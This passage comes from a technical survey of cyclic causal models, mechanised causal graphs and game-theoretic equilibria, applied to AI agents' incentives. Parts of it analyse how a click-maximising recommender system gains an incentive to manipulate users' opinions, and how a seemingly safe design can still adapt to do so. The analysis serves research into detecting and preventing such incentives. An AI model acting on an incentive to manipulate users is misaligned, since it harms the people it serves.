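The proof approximates the system by dividing time into small steps. In the approximation, each variable depends only on values from the previous step, so the graph over time has no cycles and d-separation is valid. The paper then shows that, along some sequence of ever smaller steps, the distribution of the approximation converges to that of the original system strongly enough to preserve the independence.

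The result requires the whole history of each process, so it does not apply to a single measurement of each variable or to an equilibrium. The ring of tanh equations shows that d-separation can fail in a static model even when the noise is additive. Even for complete histories, the paper proves its rules for predicting interventions from observational data only with σ-separation, and leaves the version with d-separation as a conjecture.

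σ-separation can still be informative about the repressilator. The tetR protein is the only way out of the ring to GFP, and it has an arrow that leaves the component. It therefore σ-separates the lacI protein from the GFP protein.

### From independences back to the graph

Both criteria derive independences from a graph. Learning a graph from data requires the converse assumption, that every independence in the data corresponds to a separation in the graph. This assumption is called faithfulness, and each criterion has its own version. Forré and Mooij conjecture that typical nonlinear cyclic models satisfy the σ-separation version, since all their sufficiently nonlinear simulations showed the expected dependences. The conjecture is still unproven. Linear cyclic models generally violate the σ-separation version because they have the additional independences that d-separation implies. In the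 linear four-variable model, x1 and x2 are independent given x3 and x4, and an algorithm that assumes this version of faithfulness would wrongly treat the independence as a σ-separation.

In the linear model, conditioning on x3 makes x1 and x2 dependent, and conditioning on x4 as well makes them independent again. Claassen and Mooij describe this pattern as a hallmark of cycles. A researcher can infer from it that there is feedback, but not exactly where the arrows are. If x1 pointed to x4 instead of x3, and x2 to x3 instead of x4, the graph would imply the same independences by d-separation.

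A missing edge can also be misleading here, because no set of variables d-separates x1 and x4 even though no edge joins them. Without conditioning on x3, the path 1 → 3 → 4 connects them. Conditioning on x3 opens the path 1 → 3 ← 4, on which x3 is a collider. Claassen and Mooij call such variables virtually adjacent, because an algorithm that looks only for independences cannot distinguish them from variables joined by an edge. To find out which of x3 and x4 depends directly on x1, a researcher can fix one of them, vary x1 and see whether the other changes.

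## How the policies of AI agents form cycles

An AI agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, usually depends on the environment it learned in. If other agents in that environment are also learning, each policy may depend on the others. An SCM of these policies then has cycles, even if each decision leads to an outcome without feedback.

### What incentive analysis asks

Incentive analysis predicts how an agent will behave from a diagram of its situation. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use it in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to ask which variables an optimal agent would respond to and which it would try to influence. Their diagrams are directed acyclic graphs with one decision, one or more utilities (numbers whose sum the agent maximises) and any other relevant variables. The arrows into the decision show what the agent observes.

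In one example, a university trains a model to predict the grades of new students. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and therefore the grade. Gender does not affect the grade. The model receives the student's gender and high school as inputs, but not race.

A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision. To check whether a diagram allows a response incentive, we first use d-separation to find observations that add no useful information about the utility, and delete their arrows into the decision. The diagram allows a response incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path from that variable to the decision remains. In the example, the arrow from gender is deleted, but the path from race through high school to the prediction remains. The university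 may get a model that treats students differently by race, even though race is not one of its inputs. Leaving high school out of the inputs removes this incentive.

The second question is which variables an agent has an incentive to influence. A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if the agent's expected utility depends on how its decision affects X, with the decision's other effects held fixed. This incentive is possible in a diagram if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility. For example, suppose a recommender system maximises clicks, and the posts it shows affect a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The path from posts through opinions to clicks gives the system an incentive to change the user's opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no incentive to influence them because its posts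 cannot change them.

Acyclic graphs suit these questions well. Once we choose a policy, the diagram becomes an acyclic SCM, so each policy has exactly one expected utility and we can compare policies. d-separation is also valid whatever the functions are. The diagram doesn't represent the search for the best policy. This causes no difficulty with a single decision, but with several agents, the best policy for one may depend on the policies of the others, and the diagram can't show this dependence because it has no nodes for policies.

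### Mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues add such nodes in their mechanised SCM, which has two kinds of endogenous variable. The object-level variables are the ordinary ones, such as decisions, positions and rewards. Each object-level variable V has a mechanism variable, written Ṽ, whose value specifies how V depends on its object-level parents. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the decision rule. For other variables, it may be a physical parameter, such as how slippery a floor is.

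The graph has three kinds of arrow:

- Object-level arrows join object-level variables.
- Functional arrows lead from each mechanism variable to the object-level variable it governs.
- Mechanism arrows join mechanism variables.

Kenton and colleagues require the object-level arrows to form an acyclic graph but allow cycles among the mechanism variables. They use the formalism of Bongers and colleagues to handle these cycles. No arrow leads from an object-level variable to a mechanism variable, so every cycle consists only of mechanism variables.

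The main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). Its final position (X) is the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

If the mouse chooses right, it can succeed by reaching the right square when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

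p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with the remaining probability, 0.30. If q falls to 0.1, the two numbers swap and left becomes the better choice. In general, the advantage of right over left is

(2p − 1)·(2q − 1)

so the mouse should go right if this product is positive and left if it is negative. For instance, if p is 0.25 and q is 0.9, the mouse usually slips, and it does best to aim away from the cheese.

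The best decision rule D̃ depends on p and q, the values of X̃ and Ũ, so X̃ and Ũ are parents of D̃. The mechanism arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃ run in the opposite direction to the object-level path D → X → U, because the mouse chooses its rule based on what its choice will lead to. With only one agent, these arrows do not form a cycle.

An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Suppose the mouse has played many times and learned to go right. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in a single episode, the mouse still heads right and finds the cheese only if it slips, which happens with probability 0.25. If the experimenter instead changes q to 0.1 for every episode, the mouse can learn to go left. Hammond and colleagues call the first intervention post-policy, because it comes after the agents have chosen their policies, and the second pre-policy.

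### Finding the parents of a decision rule

To discover the arrows, Kenton and colleagues use the experiment described earlier, in which the experimenter fixes all variables except two and varies one of them. They repeat it for every ordered pair of variables. The mouse model has six variables, so it has 30 ordered pairs. For each pair they try different settings of the other variables, because a single setting may not reveal an effect. For example, with q fixed at 0.5, changing p makes no difference to the best rule, but with q fixed at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 reverses it.

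This procedure can miss an influence that leaves a variable's distribution unchanged, as with the treatment that helps half of the patients and harms the other half. Kenton and colleagues therefore go too far in stating that it finds the correct graph for any SCM, including cyclic ones. Their main theorem avoids the problem by assuming that experimenters can also replace a variable's mechanism with any deterministic function of its parents, including one that makes the influence detectable.

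A second round of experiments identifies decisions and utilities. The mouse adapts to changes in p only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so it has no reason to adapt if an experimenter makes the cheese independent of its position. But its response to q does not depend on anything downstream of U, because U has no children. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow such as Ũ → D̃ terminal if the response survives when the children of U stop responding to U, and disappears when the children of D stop responding to D. They label a variable a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a decision if one enters its mechanism. In the example, U is a utility, D is a decision and X is neither.

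They prove that the whole procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

- Whatever an experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent chooses a best response in every situation it might face.
- If several decision rules are equally good, the agent takes the first in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
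- An experimenter can give each variable any deterministic dependence on its parents, in a way that lets the agents adapt.
- The decisions and utilities fall into separate groups, one for each agent, with directed paths from decisions to utilities linking the members of each group.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. It fails, for example, when a robot assists a human and both have the same utility. The procedure then treats the two as one agent.

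The experiments use an informal definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider. Whether an AI system is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. A policy whose training has finished usually stays the same when its environment changes, so by this definition it is not an agent. The training process that produced it is an agent, because training in a different environment would have led to a different policy. Kenton and colleagues also count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent.

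### When each agent responds to the other

With two agents, each agent's decision rule can be a parent of the other's. This can happen even if one agent acts first. In the earlier job market game of Hammond and colleagues, the worker first decides whether to go to university. The firm then decides whether to hire the worker, seeing the worker's education but not the worker's temperament. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working person, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

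If only hard-working people go to university, the firm's best rule is to hire graduates and no one else. But under that rule, a lazy person also gains from going to university, since the job is worth 5 and the degree costs 2. Once everyone goes, a degree no longer indicates temperament, and the firm should hire graduates only if more than a third of all workers are hard-working. Each side's best rule therefore depends on the other's, so the mechanism graph has a cycle, although the object-level graph has only an arrow from the worker's decision to the firm's.

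We can find this cycle without computing best responses. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced a graphical test in 2003 for whether one decision rule is relevant to another, and Kenton and colleagues use a version that covers every mechanism variable. To test whether the mechanism of V is a parent of a decision's rule, we add a new parent to V in the object-level graph. The mechanism arrow exists if the new parent is d-connected to the agent's utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and what the agent observes.

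In the job market game, a new parent of the worker's decision has a path to the firm's utility through the worker's temperament. The worker's decision is a collider on this path, and the path is open because the firm observes that decision. If the firm could also observe temperament, that would block the path. The firm would then hire exactly the hard-working people whatever the worker's rule was, and there would be no cycle.

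A model of pollution from Jørgensen and colleagues gives a numerical example. Each country gains from its own emissions but suffers from the total. For two countries with emissions q1 and q2, let the first have the utility

4·q1 − q1² − (q1 + q2)²

and the second the same with q1 and q2 exchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best responses

q1 = 1 − q2/2

q2 = 1 − q1/2

These are Haavelmo's pair of equations with both coefficients equal to −½ and no noise. The product of the coefficients is ¼, so there is exactly one solution, in which each country emits ⅔.

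Now suppose the first country introduces a tax that lowers its benefit per unit of emissions from 4 to 3. Its best response becomes q1 = ¾ − q2/2. The effect depends on which countries know about the tax when they choose their policies. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions to cases like this, where each agent sees only some of the interventions.

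| Who adapts to the tax | Emissions of country 1 | Emissions of country 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Country 1 only | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

If both countries adapt, the second emits more because the first emits less, and the first then cuts its emissions further. A forecast that ignored the cycle would underestimate the first country's reduction and overestimate the reduction in total emissions.

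Best responses miss some of the ways agents can influence one another. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which agent A's decision affects only agent B's utility, while B's decision affects A's utility. A could benefit from choosing a rule that leads B to adopt one more favourable to A. But a best response takes B's rule as fixed, and A's decision then makes no difference to A's utility. The procedure finds no arrows into A's rule, so it wrongly classifies A's decision as an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

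### The actor-critic puzzle

Actor-critic methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They split the system into an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state S and through it the reward R. The critic supplies a table Q with a predicted reward for each action. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the predicted reward for its chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate.

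The single-agent criterion, applied separately to the actor and the critic, suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state. The path from decision to utility is Q → Y → W for the critic and A → Y for the actor, and neither path passes through S or R. Yet the whole system learns to choose actions that lead to rewarding states, so it does influence the state in pursuit of reward. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this kind of case as a reason to doubt incentive analysis, using a diagram that treated the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary variable.

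Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong, because experiments on the mechanisms would reveal two agents. The critic's rule responds to S̃, the mechanism by which actions lead to states, because accurate predictions depend on that mechanism. The actor's rule responds to the critic's rule but does not respond to S̃ when the critic's rule is held fixed, so S̃ affects it only through the critic's rule. Because the system has two agents, the single-agent criterion does not apply. They also suggest a coarser diagram with a single agent that maximises the reward. In that diagram, the state does have an instrumental control incentive. They do not explain what justifies replacing one diagram with the other.

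Jørgensen and colleagues supply the justification. Suppose there are two actions and two states, both numbered 0 and 1. Let s_a be the probability that action a leads to state 1, and let r0 and r1 be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. An accurate critic predicts

Q(a) = (1 − s_a)·r0 + s_a·r1

and the actor chooses action 1 if Q(0) ≤ Q(1). For example, if r0 = 0.1, r1 = 0.9, s_0 = 0.2 and s_1 = 0.8, the predictions are 0.26 and 0.74, so the actor chooses action 1. If s_0 and s_1 swap values, it chooses action 0.

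The coarser model leaves out the critic and substitutes its formula into the actor's rule. The combined agent compares the expected rewards of the two actions directly, so its rule is a best response with the reward as its utility. By Proposition 17 of Jørgensen and colleagues, this model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one. The two models therefore give the same distributions of action, state and reward, without intervention and after every intervention on the mechanisms that the coarser model includes. Every setting of the coarser model's mechanisms must also have a counterpart in the detailed model. The path from action through state to reward then gives the combined agent an incentive to influence the state.

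This is the same substitution that hides the middle mass in the spring model, and it similarly limits the coarser model, which cannot describe an experiment that intervenes on the critic.

Whether the mechanism graph has a cycle also depends on what the critic predicts for actions that the actor never takes. Jørgensen and colleagues' critic is accurate for both actions whatever the actor does, so its rule does not depend on the actor's and the graph has no cycle. But the critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the chosen action, so a critic that predicts 0 for every untried action does equally well. That critic's rule does depend on the actor's.

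With the numbers above, this second critic creates a cycle with two solutions. If the actor always takes action 1, the predictions for actions 0 and 1 are 0 and 0.74, so the actor does not switch. If it always takes action 0, the predictions are 0.26 and 0, so again it does not switch. The coarser model allows only action 1, so it is no longer a valid abstraction. A real system could get stuck in the same way if it explored too little.

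Jørgensen and colleagues also test whether a few large agents can stand in for many small ones. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on pollution, and each citizen's best vote may depend on everyone else's. A coarser model treats each country as a single agent, and how well it works depends on the voting rule. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and used this model to predict the countries' emissions. Its error was 95% lower than that of a constant forecast when each country used a voting scheme that maximises the citizens' total utility, and 89% lower under median voting. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, its error was 9% higher than the constant forecast's.

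### Do mechanisms have to be independent?

Arrows between mechanisms conflict with a common assumption in causal research, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. According to this principle, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For instance, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in every country, however mountainous it is. Many methods for learning causal structure from data rely on this principle.

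Kenton and colleagues respond that the principle fails when agents are involved. The mouse's decision rule changes when the ice becomes more slippery, so the two mechanisms are not independent. Kenton and colleagues keep only the weaker assumption that no terminal arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables. They suggest using their experiments to find where the full principle fails, so that researchers can still rely on it elsewhere. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a related result for coarser models, under a condition on how those models merge values. A coarse variable cannot be an agent in any interesting sense if the detailed mechanisms behind it never respond to other mechanisms.

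Dependent mechanisms can also undermine the single-agent criteria. To stop a recommender from manipulating users, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the new diagram, no path leads from posts to the utility through the user's changed opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user.

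Kenton and colleagues illustrate this warning with a case in which developers fit the prediction model to past user data. A change in how people react to posts then also changes the predictions. The mechanism behind the user's changed opinions therefore influences the utility's mechanism, and through it the recommender's policy. The system again adapts to how its posts change people, although its object-level diagram is the same as a safe design's. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the single-agent criteria are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

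### Which variables are mechanisms?

Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, raised another objection in a comment on the summary by Kenton and colleagues. Physical systems do not come with their variables already divided into object-level and mechanism variables. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and whether an ant decides to fight because it wants to save its queen, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Carey thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

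Tom Everitt, an author of both papers, agreed that the formalism needs the division but replied that a repeated game supplies it naturally. In an example from the appendix of Kenton and colleagues, a program repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If we hide the first round's choice and reward, the path through them becomes a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. Treating the mechanisms of the two rounds as the same variables then gives a mechanised SCM. The choices and rewards, which vary from round to round, are object-level variables, and whatever governs them across rounds is a mechanism.

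The construction also explains the dependence between mechanisms as the result of an ordinary learning process that the model leaves out. Policies can form cycles in the same way, when each agent learns from rounds that the other's policy has shaped. However, the division is clear only if policies stay fixed within a round, so it does not fit an agent that changes its policy partway through in response to a single event.

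Everitt answered that humans would have evolved a different reflex in a different world, so the reflex results from adaptation by evolution, much as a thermostat results from its designers' choices. The answer therefore depends on how much of a system's history the model includes.

Which variables count as decisions and utilities also depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues accept. Suppose an engineer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead. All three models describe the same engineer and factory, and each correctly predicts the results of the experiments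 that its variables allow.

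## Whether a best response is a function or a relation

An agent sometimes has several decision rules that serve it equally well, so a mechanised SCM, which has a variable for each agent's rule, needs a convention for ties. Hammond and colleagues let the agent adopt any of the tied rules, while Jørgensen and colleagues give each agent a function that returns exactly one. Jørgensen and colleagues call this a slight departure, but the choice affects which equilibria a game has, and sometimes whether it has any.

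### The two definitions

In a mechanised game, as Hammond and colleagues define it, each decision D has a rationality relation r_D. This is a set of pairs (c, π), where c is a setting of the other mechanism variables and π is a decision rule that the agent might adopt in that setting. We write r_D(c) for the set of rules that the agent might adopt in c. The relation must be serial, meaning that every r_D(c) contains at least one rule, though it may contain more.

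Under the best-response relation, r_D(c) contains every rule that maximises the agent's expected utility in c. A rational outcome assigns each decision D a rule in r_D(c), given the other rules. If each agent makes only one decision, the rational outcomes under best response are the Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own rule. Rational outcomes correspond to the solutions of a cyclic SCM, so a game may have one, several or none.

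Hammond and colleagues use relations because an agent may be indifferent between rules, in which case maximising utility does not determine which one it takes. Relations can also describe agents that don't maximise, such as one that accepts any rule whose expected utility is within a small ε of the best.

Jørgensen and colleagues instead give each mechanism variable X a function F_X of the others, and their solutions are the points that satisfy all the equations X = F_X at once. They keep rationality relations only to test whether an agent responds rationally, which it does if F_X(c) belongs to r_X(c) for every c.

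They do not say why they prefer functions to relations. They do defend using functions with parameters for the object-level variables, as natural for agents whose strategies are neural networks, but that is a separate choice. Functions make some of their definitions easier to apply. For example, every variable passes their test for being an agent if it is given a constant utility, because all rules are then equally good. To exclude such cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Whether the behaviour differs is definite for a function, but not for a relation that allows every rule in every setting.

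The cyclic SCMs of Bongers and colleagues can express both conventions. The rule π can have the equation π = f(π, c), where f returns π if π is in r_D(c) and a different rule otherwise. The equation then holds for exactly the rules in r_D(c). This construction requires at least two possible rules and a measurable relation. If r_D(c) has more than one member for some c, the variable π has a self-cycle, as in the earlier equation r = r for two equally good rules.

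The convention can also change which arrows the graph has. For Hammond and colleagues, a mechanism variable is relevant to a decision rule if changing it can change the set r_D(c). With functions, the variable is relevant if changing it can change the single output, which can depend on how the agent breaks ties. Jørgensen and colleagues state that a player who best responds will not react to the other player's payoffs if the other player's rule stays fixed. That is true only if the player ignores those payoffs when breaking ties. A player who breaks ties in the other's favour still passes their test, but its function depends on the other's payoffs, which adds an arrow. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents break ties in a fixed order.

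### Coordination and matching pennies

Two small games show what the equations look like. Each player chooses 0 or 1 without randomising, which game theorists call a pure strategy. In the coordination game, both players win 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they differ. The best responses are the equations of the two drivers who copy each other:

s1 = s2

s2 = s1

The solutions are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the game has two pure equilibria.

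In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match, and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. Player 2 therefore wants to choose the opposite of player 1:

s1 = s2

s2 = 1 − s1

Substituting gives s1 = 1 − s1, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Each player has a best response to every choice the other might make, so the relations are serial, but no pair of choices satisfies both relations. The two games have the same graph, with an arrow in each direction, so the graph does not determine whether an equilibrium exists.

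We can see the difference by following the best responses from one player to the other. In the coordination game, player 2 answers 1 with 1, and player 1 answers 1 with 1, so the loop closes after two steps. In matching pennies, player 2 answers 1 with 0, player 1 answers 0 with 0, player 2 answers 0 with 1, and player 1 answers 1 with 1, so the loop takes four steps. A pure equilibrium is a loop of two steps. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) studies two-player games with random payoffs by treating best responses as a mapping with cycles. If payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, ties between pure strategies have probability zero, so functions and relations give the same equilibria.

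Ties are more likely when someone designs the payoffs. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* has an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner gets five years and the other goes free. A designer then lets both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. If Bob cooperates, Alice now goes free whatever she does. If best responses are relations, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the game as Alice sees it, along with mutual defection. If they are functions, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players break the tie in favour of cooperating. In the paper, Alice chooses between cooperating and defecting at random, while Bob defects because he does not know about the change. The expected total jail time rises from 4 to 4.5 years, although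 the designer only made one outcome better.

### Ties between mixed strategies

Ties are unavoidable once players can randomise. In matching pennies, let p be the probability that player 1 chooses 1, and q the probability that player 2 does. Player 1's expected winnings are (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and player 2 loses the same amount. The best-response relations are:

- r1(q) is {1} if q is above ½, {0} if q is below ½, and every number from 0 to 1 if q is ½.
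- r2(p) is {0} if p is above ½, {1} if p is below ½, and every number from 0 to 1 if p is ½.

If q were above ½, p would have to be 1, which would force q to be 0, a contradiction. A q below ½ leads to a contradiction in the same way. So q must be ½, and player 2 chooses ½ only if p is also ½. The only solution is (½, ½).

If the best responses are functions instead of relations, each player has a fixed response to a tie, say t1 for player 1 when q is ½ and t2 for player 2 when p is ½. The functions agree with the relations everywhere else, so (½, ½) is still the only possible solution. It is a solution if and only if t1 and t2 are both ½. If t1 is 0.4, both players still pass the rationality test of Jørgensen and colleagues, but the model has no solution and therefore makes no prediction.

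An economist who wants a model to reproduce standard game theory will count this against functions. However, a tied player has no reason to choose ½ over 0.4, since both earn the same. Player 1's ½ is needed only to keep player 2 indifferent. If real players break ties in some other way, the functional model correctly implies that they have no stable pair of rules. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that learning algorithms can cycle through strategies, which models of equilibria do not capture.

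Every solution of a model with rational functions is a rational outcome of the relations. Conversely, for any rational outcome, we can choose rational functions that have it as a solution by making each agent's function return that agent's equilibrium rule when the others play theirs. The rational outcomes are therefore all the solutions that can be obtained by varying the permissible tie-breaking functions, but a single set of functions may not have all of them as solutions.

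Jørgensen and colleagues overlook this in an appendix on the "battle of the sexes", a game in which two people want to spend the evening together. Player 1 gets 2 if both go to the opera and 1 if both go to the football. Player 2 gets 1 if both go to the opera and 2 if both go to the football. Both get nothing if they go to different places. They require only that each function return some best response, but state that the equations have three solutions. Two are the pure equilibria. In the third, player 1 chooses the opera with probability ⅔ and player 2 with probability ⅓. This is a solution only if, when the players are indifferent, player 1's function returns exactly ⅔ and player 2's returns exactly ⅓. Otherwise, the equations have only two solutions.

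Some games have more equilibria than any set of functions can represent. In the job market game, suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one kind of equilibrium, everyone goes to university and the firm hires graduates. The firm then never meets a non-graduate, so its payoff does not depend on whether it would hire one. Going to university is a best response for the workers as long as the firm would hire a non-graduate with probability at most 3/5. Every probability from 0 to 3/5 therefore gives a different equilibrium, and a function for the firm can select at most one of them.

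Randomising does not always produce an equilibrium either. Hammond and colleagues usually have agents randomise separately at each decision. They show that a game may then have no Nash equilibrium if an agent makes several decisions. An equilibrium exists if the arrows among each agent's own decision rules form no cycle. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* says that a game with best responses always has an equilibrium, but this needs a condition like this one.

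### Every equilibrium or some equilibrium

If a game has several equilibria, a causal question may have several answers. Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a question about an intervention as the set of probabilities under the rational outcomes. For a post-policy intervention, which the agents cannot respond to, the modeller uses the rational outcomes of the original game. For a pre-policy intervention, the modeller first recomputes the rational outcomes for the changed game. To get a yes or no, the modeller asks whether a statement holds in every equilibrium or in at least one.

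When half of the workers are hard-working, as before, the job market game has three kinds of equilibrium. The table shows the worker's expected utility in each, and how it changes if someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing.

| Who goes to university | Worker's expected utility | If forced to go |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| Half of the hard-working | 4 | 3.5 |
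| Everyone | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The range in the top row comes from another tie. If no one goes to university, the firm can hire graduates with any probability, because it never meets one. The expected utility of a worker forced to go then depends on that probability. Hammond and colleagues list only −1.5 and 3.5 as answers, but their definition also includes every value in between. The table shows that forcing the worker to go does not raise the worker's utility in any equilibrium, and that it makes the worker's expected utility negative in at least one.

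Pre-policy interventions are harder to judge. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this. The firm then learns nothing about temperament from a degree, so it hires everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25. This is higher than in two of the original equilibria and lower than in the one where no one goes to university. The equilibria before and after the intervention are not paired up, so whether the lottery helps the worker depends on which ones the modeller chooses to compare.

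*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* suggests a cautious test, in which the worst equilibrium after the intervention must be at least as good as the best one before it. In its example, the aim is for the worker to get a job, and the intervention makes every worker hard-working. The worker is then hired with probability 1 in every equilibrium, so the intervention passes. Leaving the game alone also passes if the players use only pure strategies, but not if they can randomise. In the equilibrium where half of the hard-working workers go to university, the worker is hired with probability 0.85. (The paper gives 0.9, which is the probability for a hard-working worker.) The paper's algorithm for answering such questions draws one equilibrium at random at each stage, so a single run cannot show that something holds in every equilibrium.

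A modeller can also average over equilibria. Hammond and colleagues do this for a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. In their model, 72% of customers are willing to switch insurer if the saving covers a switching cost of £38, and the rest never switch. Before the ban, existing customers pay £244 and new ones £206. The difference is exactly £38, so the customers willing to switch are indifferent between switching and staying. The share of all customers who switch is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%, depending on which firm's customers do. After the ban it is 0% or 43.2%. With equal weights on the equilibria, the average falls from 36% to 21.6%, and Hammond and colleagues conclude that the ban reduces switching.

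This conclusion depends on the weights, since a move from 0% to 43.2% would be an increase. The outcomes with switching before the ban are also not equilibria of the game as the paper describes it. If all of a firm's willing customers left at £244, the firm could charge £243 and keep them. With costs of £206 per policy, its average profit per existing customer would rise from about £11 to £37. One agent's tie-breaking can change another agent's best response, so a modeller cannot vary the tie-breaking freely while holding prices fixed.

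Counterfactual questions raise the same difficulty. In the example of the two drivers, the actual drivers could settle on one side and their counterfactual copies on the other. Hammond and colleagues mostly accept such answers. Under what they call the simplicity principle, they recompute all decision rules after a pre-policy intervention, even if the intervention changes no best response. They also describe an alternative that keeps as much as possible of what is known about the actual rules.

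### Comparing the equilibria of two models

Jørgensen and colleagues also use sets of solutions to decide when a group of agents behaves like a single agent. The criterion that justified merging the actor and the critic requires the detailed model and the coarser one to give the same set of distributions.

A coordination game with a shared utility can fail this test. Suppose two agents each get 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. If each agent plays a best response to the other, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both solutions, because neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. A single agent that controlled both choices would pick (1, 1). The two-agent model therefore has two solutions and the single-agent model has one, so the pair does not count as one agent.

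If each agent instead acts like a first mover and expects the other to adapt, both choose 1, and the paper concludes that the pair does form a single agent. This conclusion has to hold for other shared utilities, including one that gives 2 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). One agent might then break the tie with 0 and the other with 1, and they would get nothing. The result therefore needs the further assumption that the agents break ties in a compatible way.

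The earlier simulation of voting on pollution applies the same idea to five countries. A citizen's utility is a·q − b·q² − d·Q², where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ between citizens. The experimenters lower the values of a, as a tax or a campaign might, and compute the resulting equilibrium among the voters. In the coarser model, each country has a utility of the same form with coefficients A, B and D. In this model's only equilibrium, the total is

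Q = ½·Σ(A/B) / (1 + Σ(D/B))

where the sums run over the countries. (For the earlier example of two countries with A = 4 and B = D = 1, this gives 4/3, as before.) The researchers estimate D/B by regression and train a neural network to predict each country's A/B from the changes in its citizens' preferences. They used 1,000 interventions for training and 500 for testing. The table shows the mean absolute error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The constant forecast always predicts the level of pollution without any intervention.

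| Voting mechanism | Countries as agents | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country picks the level that maximises their total utility. That total has the same form as the country's utility, so the coarser model is exact and the error of 0.062 comes only from estimation. Under median voting, each country adopts its median citizen's preferred level. The coarser model is not guaranteed to be exact in this case, but the error is still small. With a random dictator, pollution depends on which citizen is drawn, and no single forecast can match every possible draw. Part of the large error therefore comes from the randomness of the draw, as the constant forecast's error of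 4.645 suggests.

The simulation tests less than the definition requires, because it compares one equilibrium with one prediction rather than comparing two sets of distributions. For median voting, the researchers find the equilibrium by starting from zero pollution and repeatedly moving part of the way towards the best responses. This procedure would miss any other equilibria.

### Best responses as equations between actions

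*Equilibrium Causal Games* uses functions but adds a rule for selecting an equilibrium. The endogenous variables of its SCM are the players' actions or the probabilities of those actions, and the structural equations are the conditions for an equilibrium. An experimenter can fix a variable, change a payoff, add or remove players, or replace the selection rule. The modeller then solves the equations again, so the players always respond to the change, as with a pre-policy intervention.

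One of the equilibrium concepts it allows makes ties harmless. In a logit response, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. For matching pennies the equations are

p = 1/(1 + e^(−2λ(2q − 1)))

q = 1/(1 + e^(2λ(2p − 1)))

If q is ½, the first equation gives p = ½, and if p is ½, the second gives q = ½. Since p rises with q while q falls with p, (½, ½) is the only solution for every positive λ. As λ grows, the logit response approaches a best response that gives each action probability ½ when the player is tied. So a model with functions can recover the mixed equilibrium, provided tied players randomise evenly.

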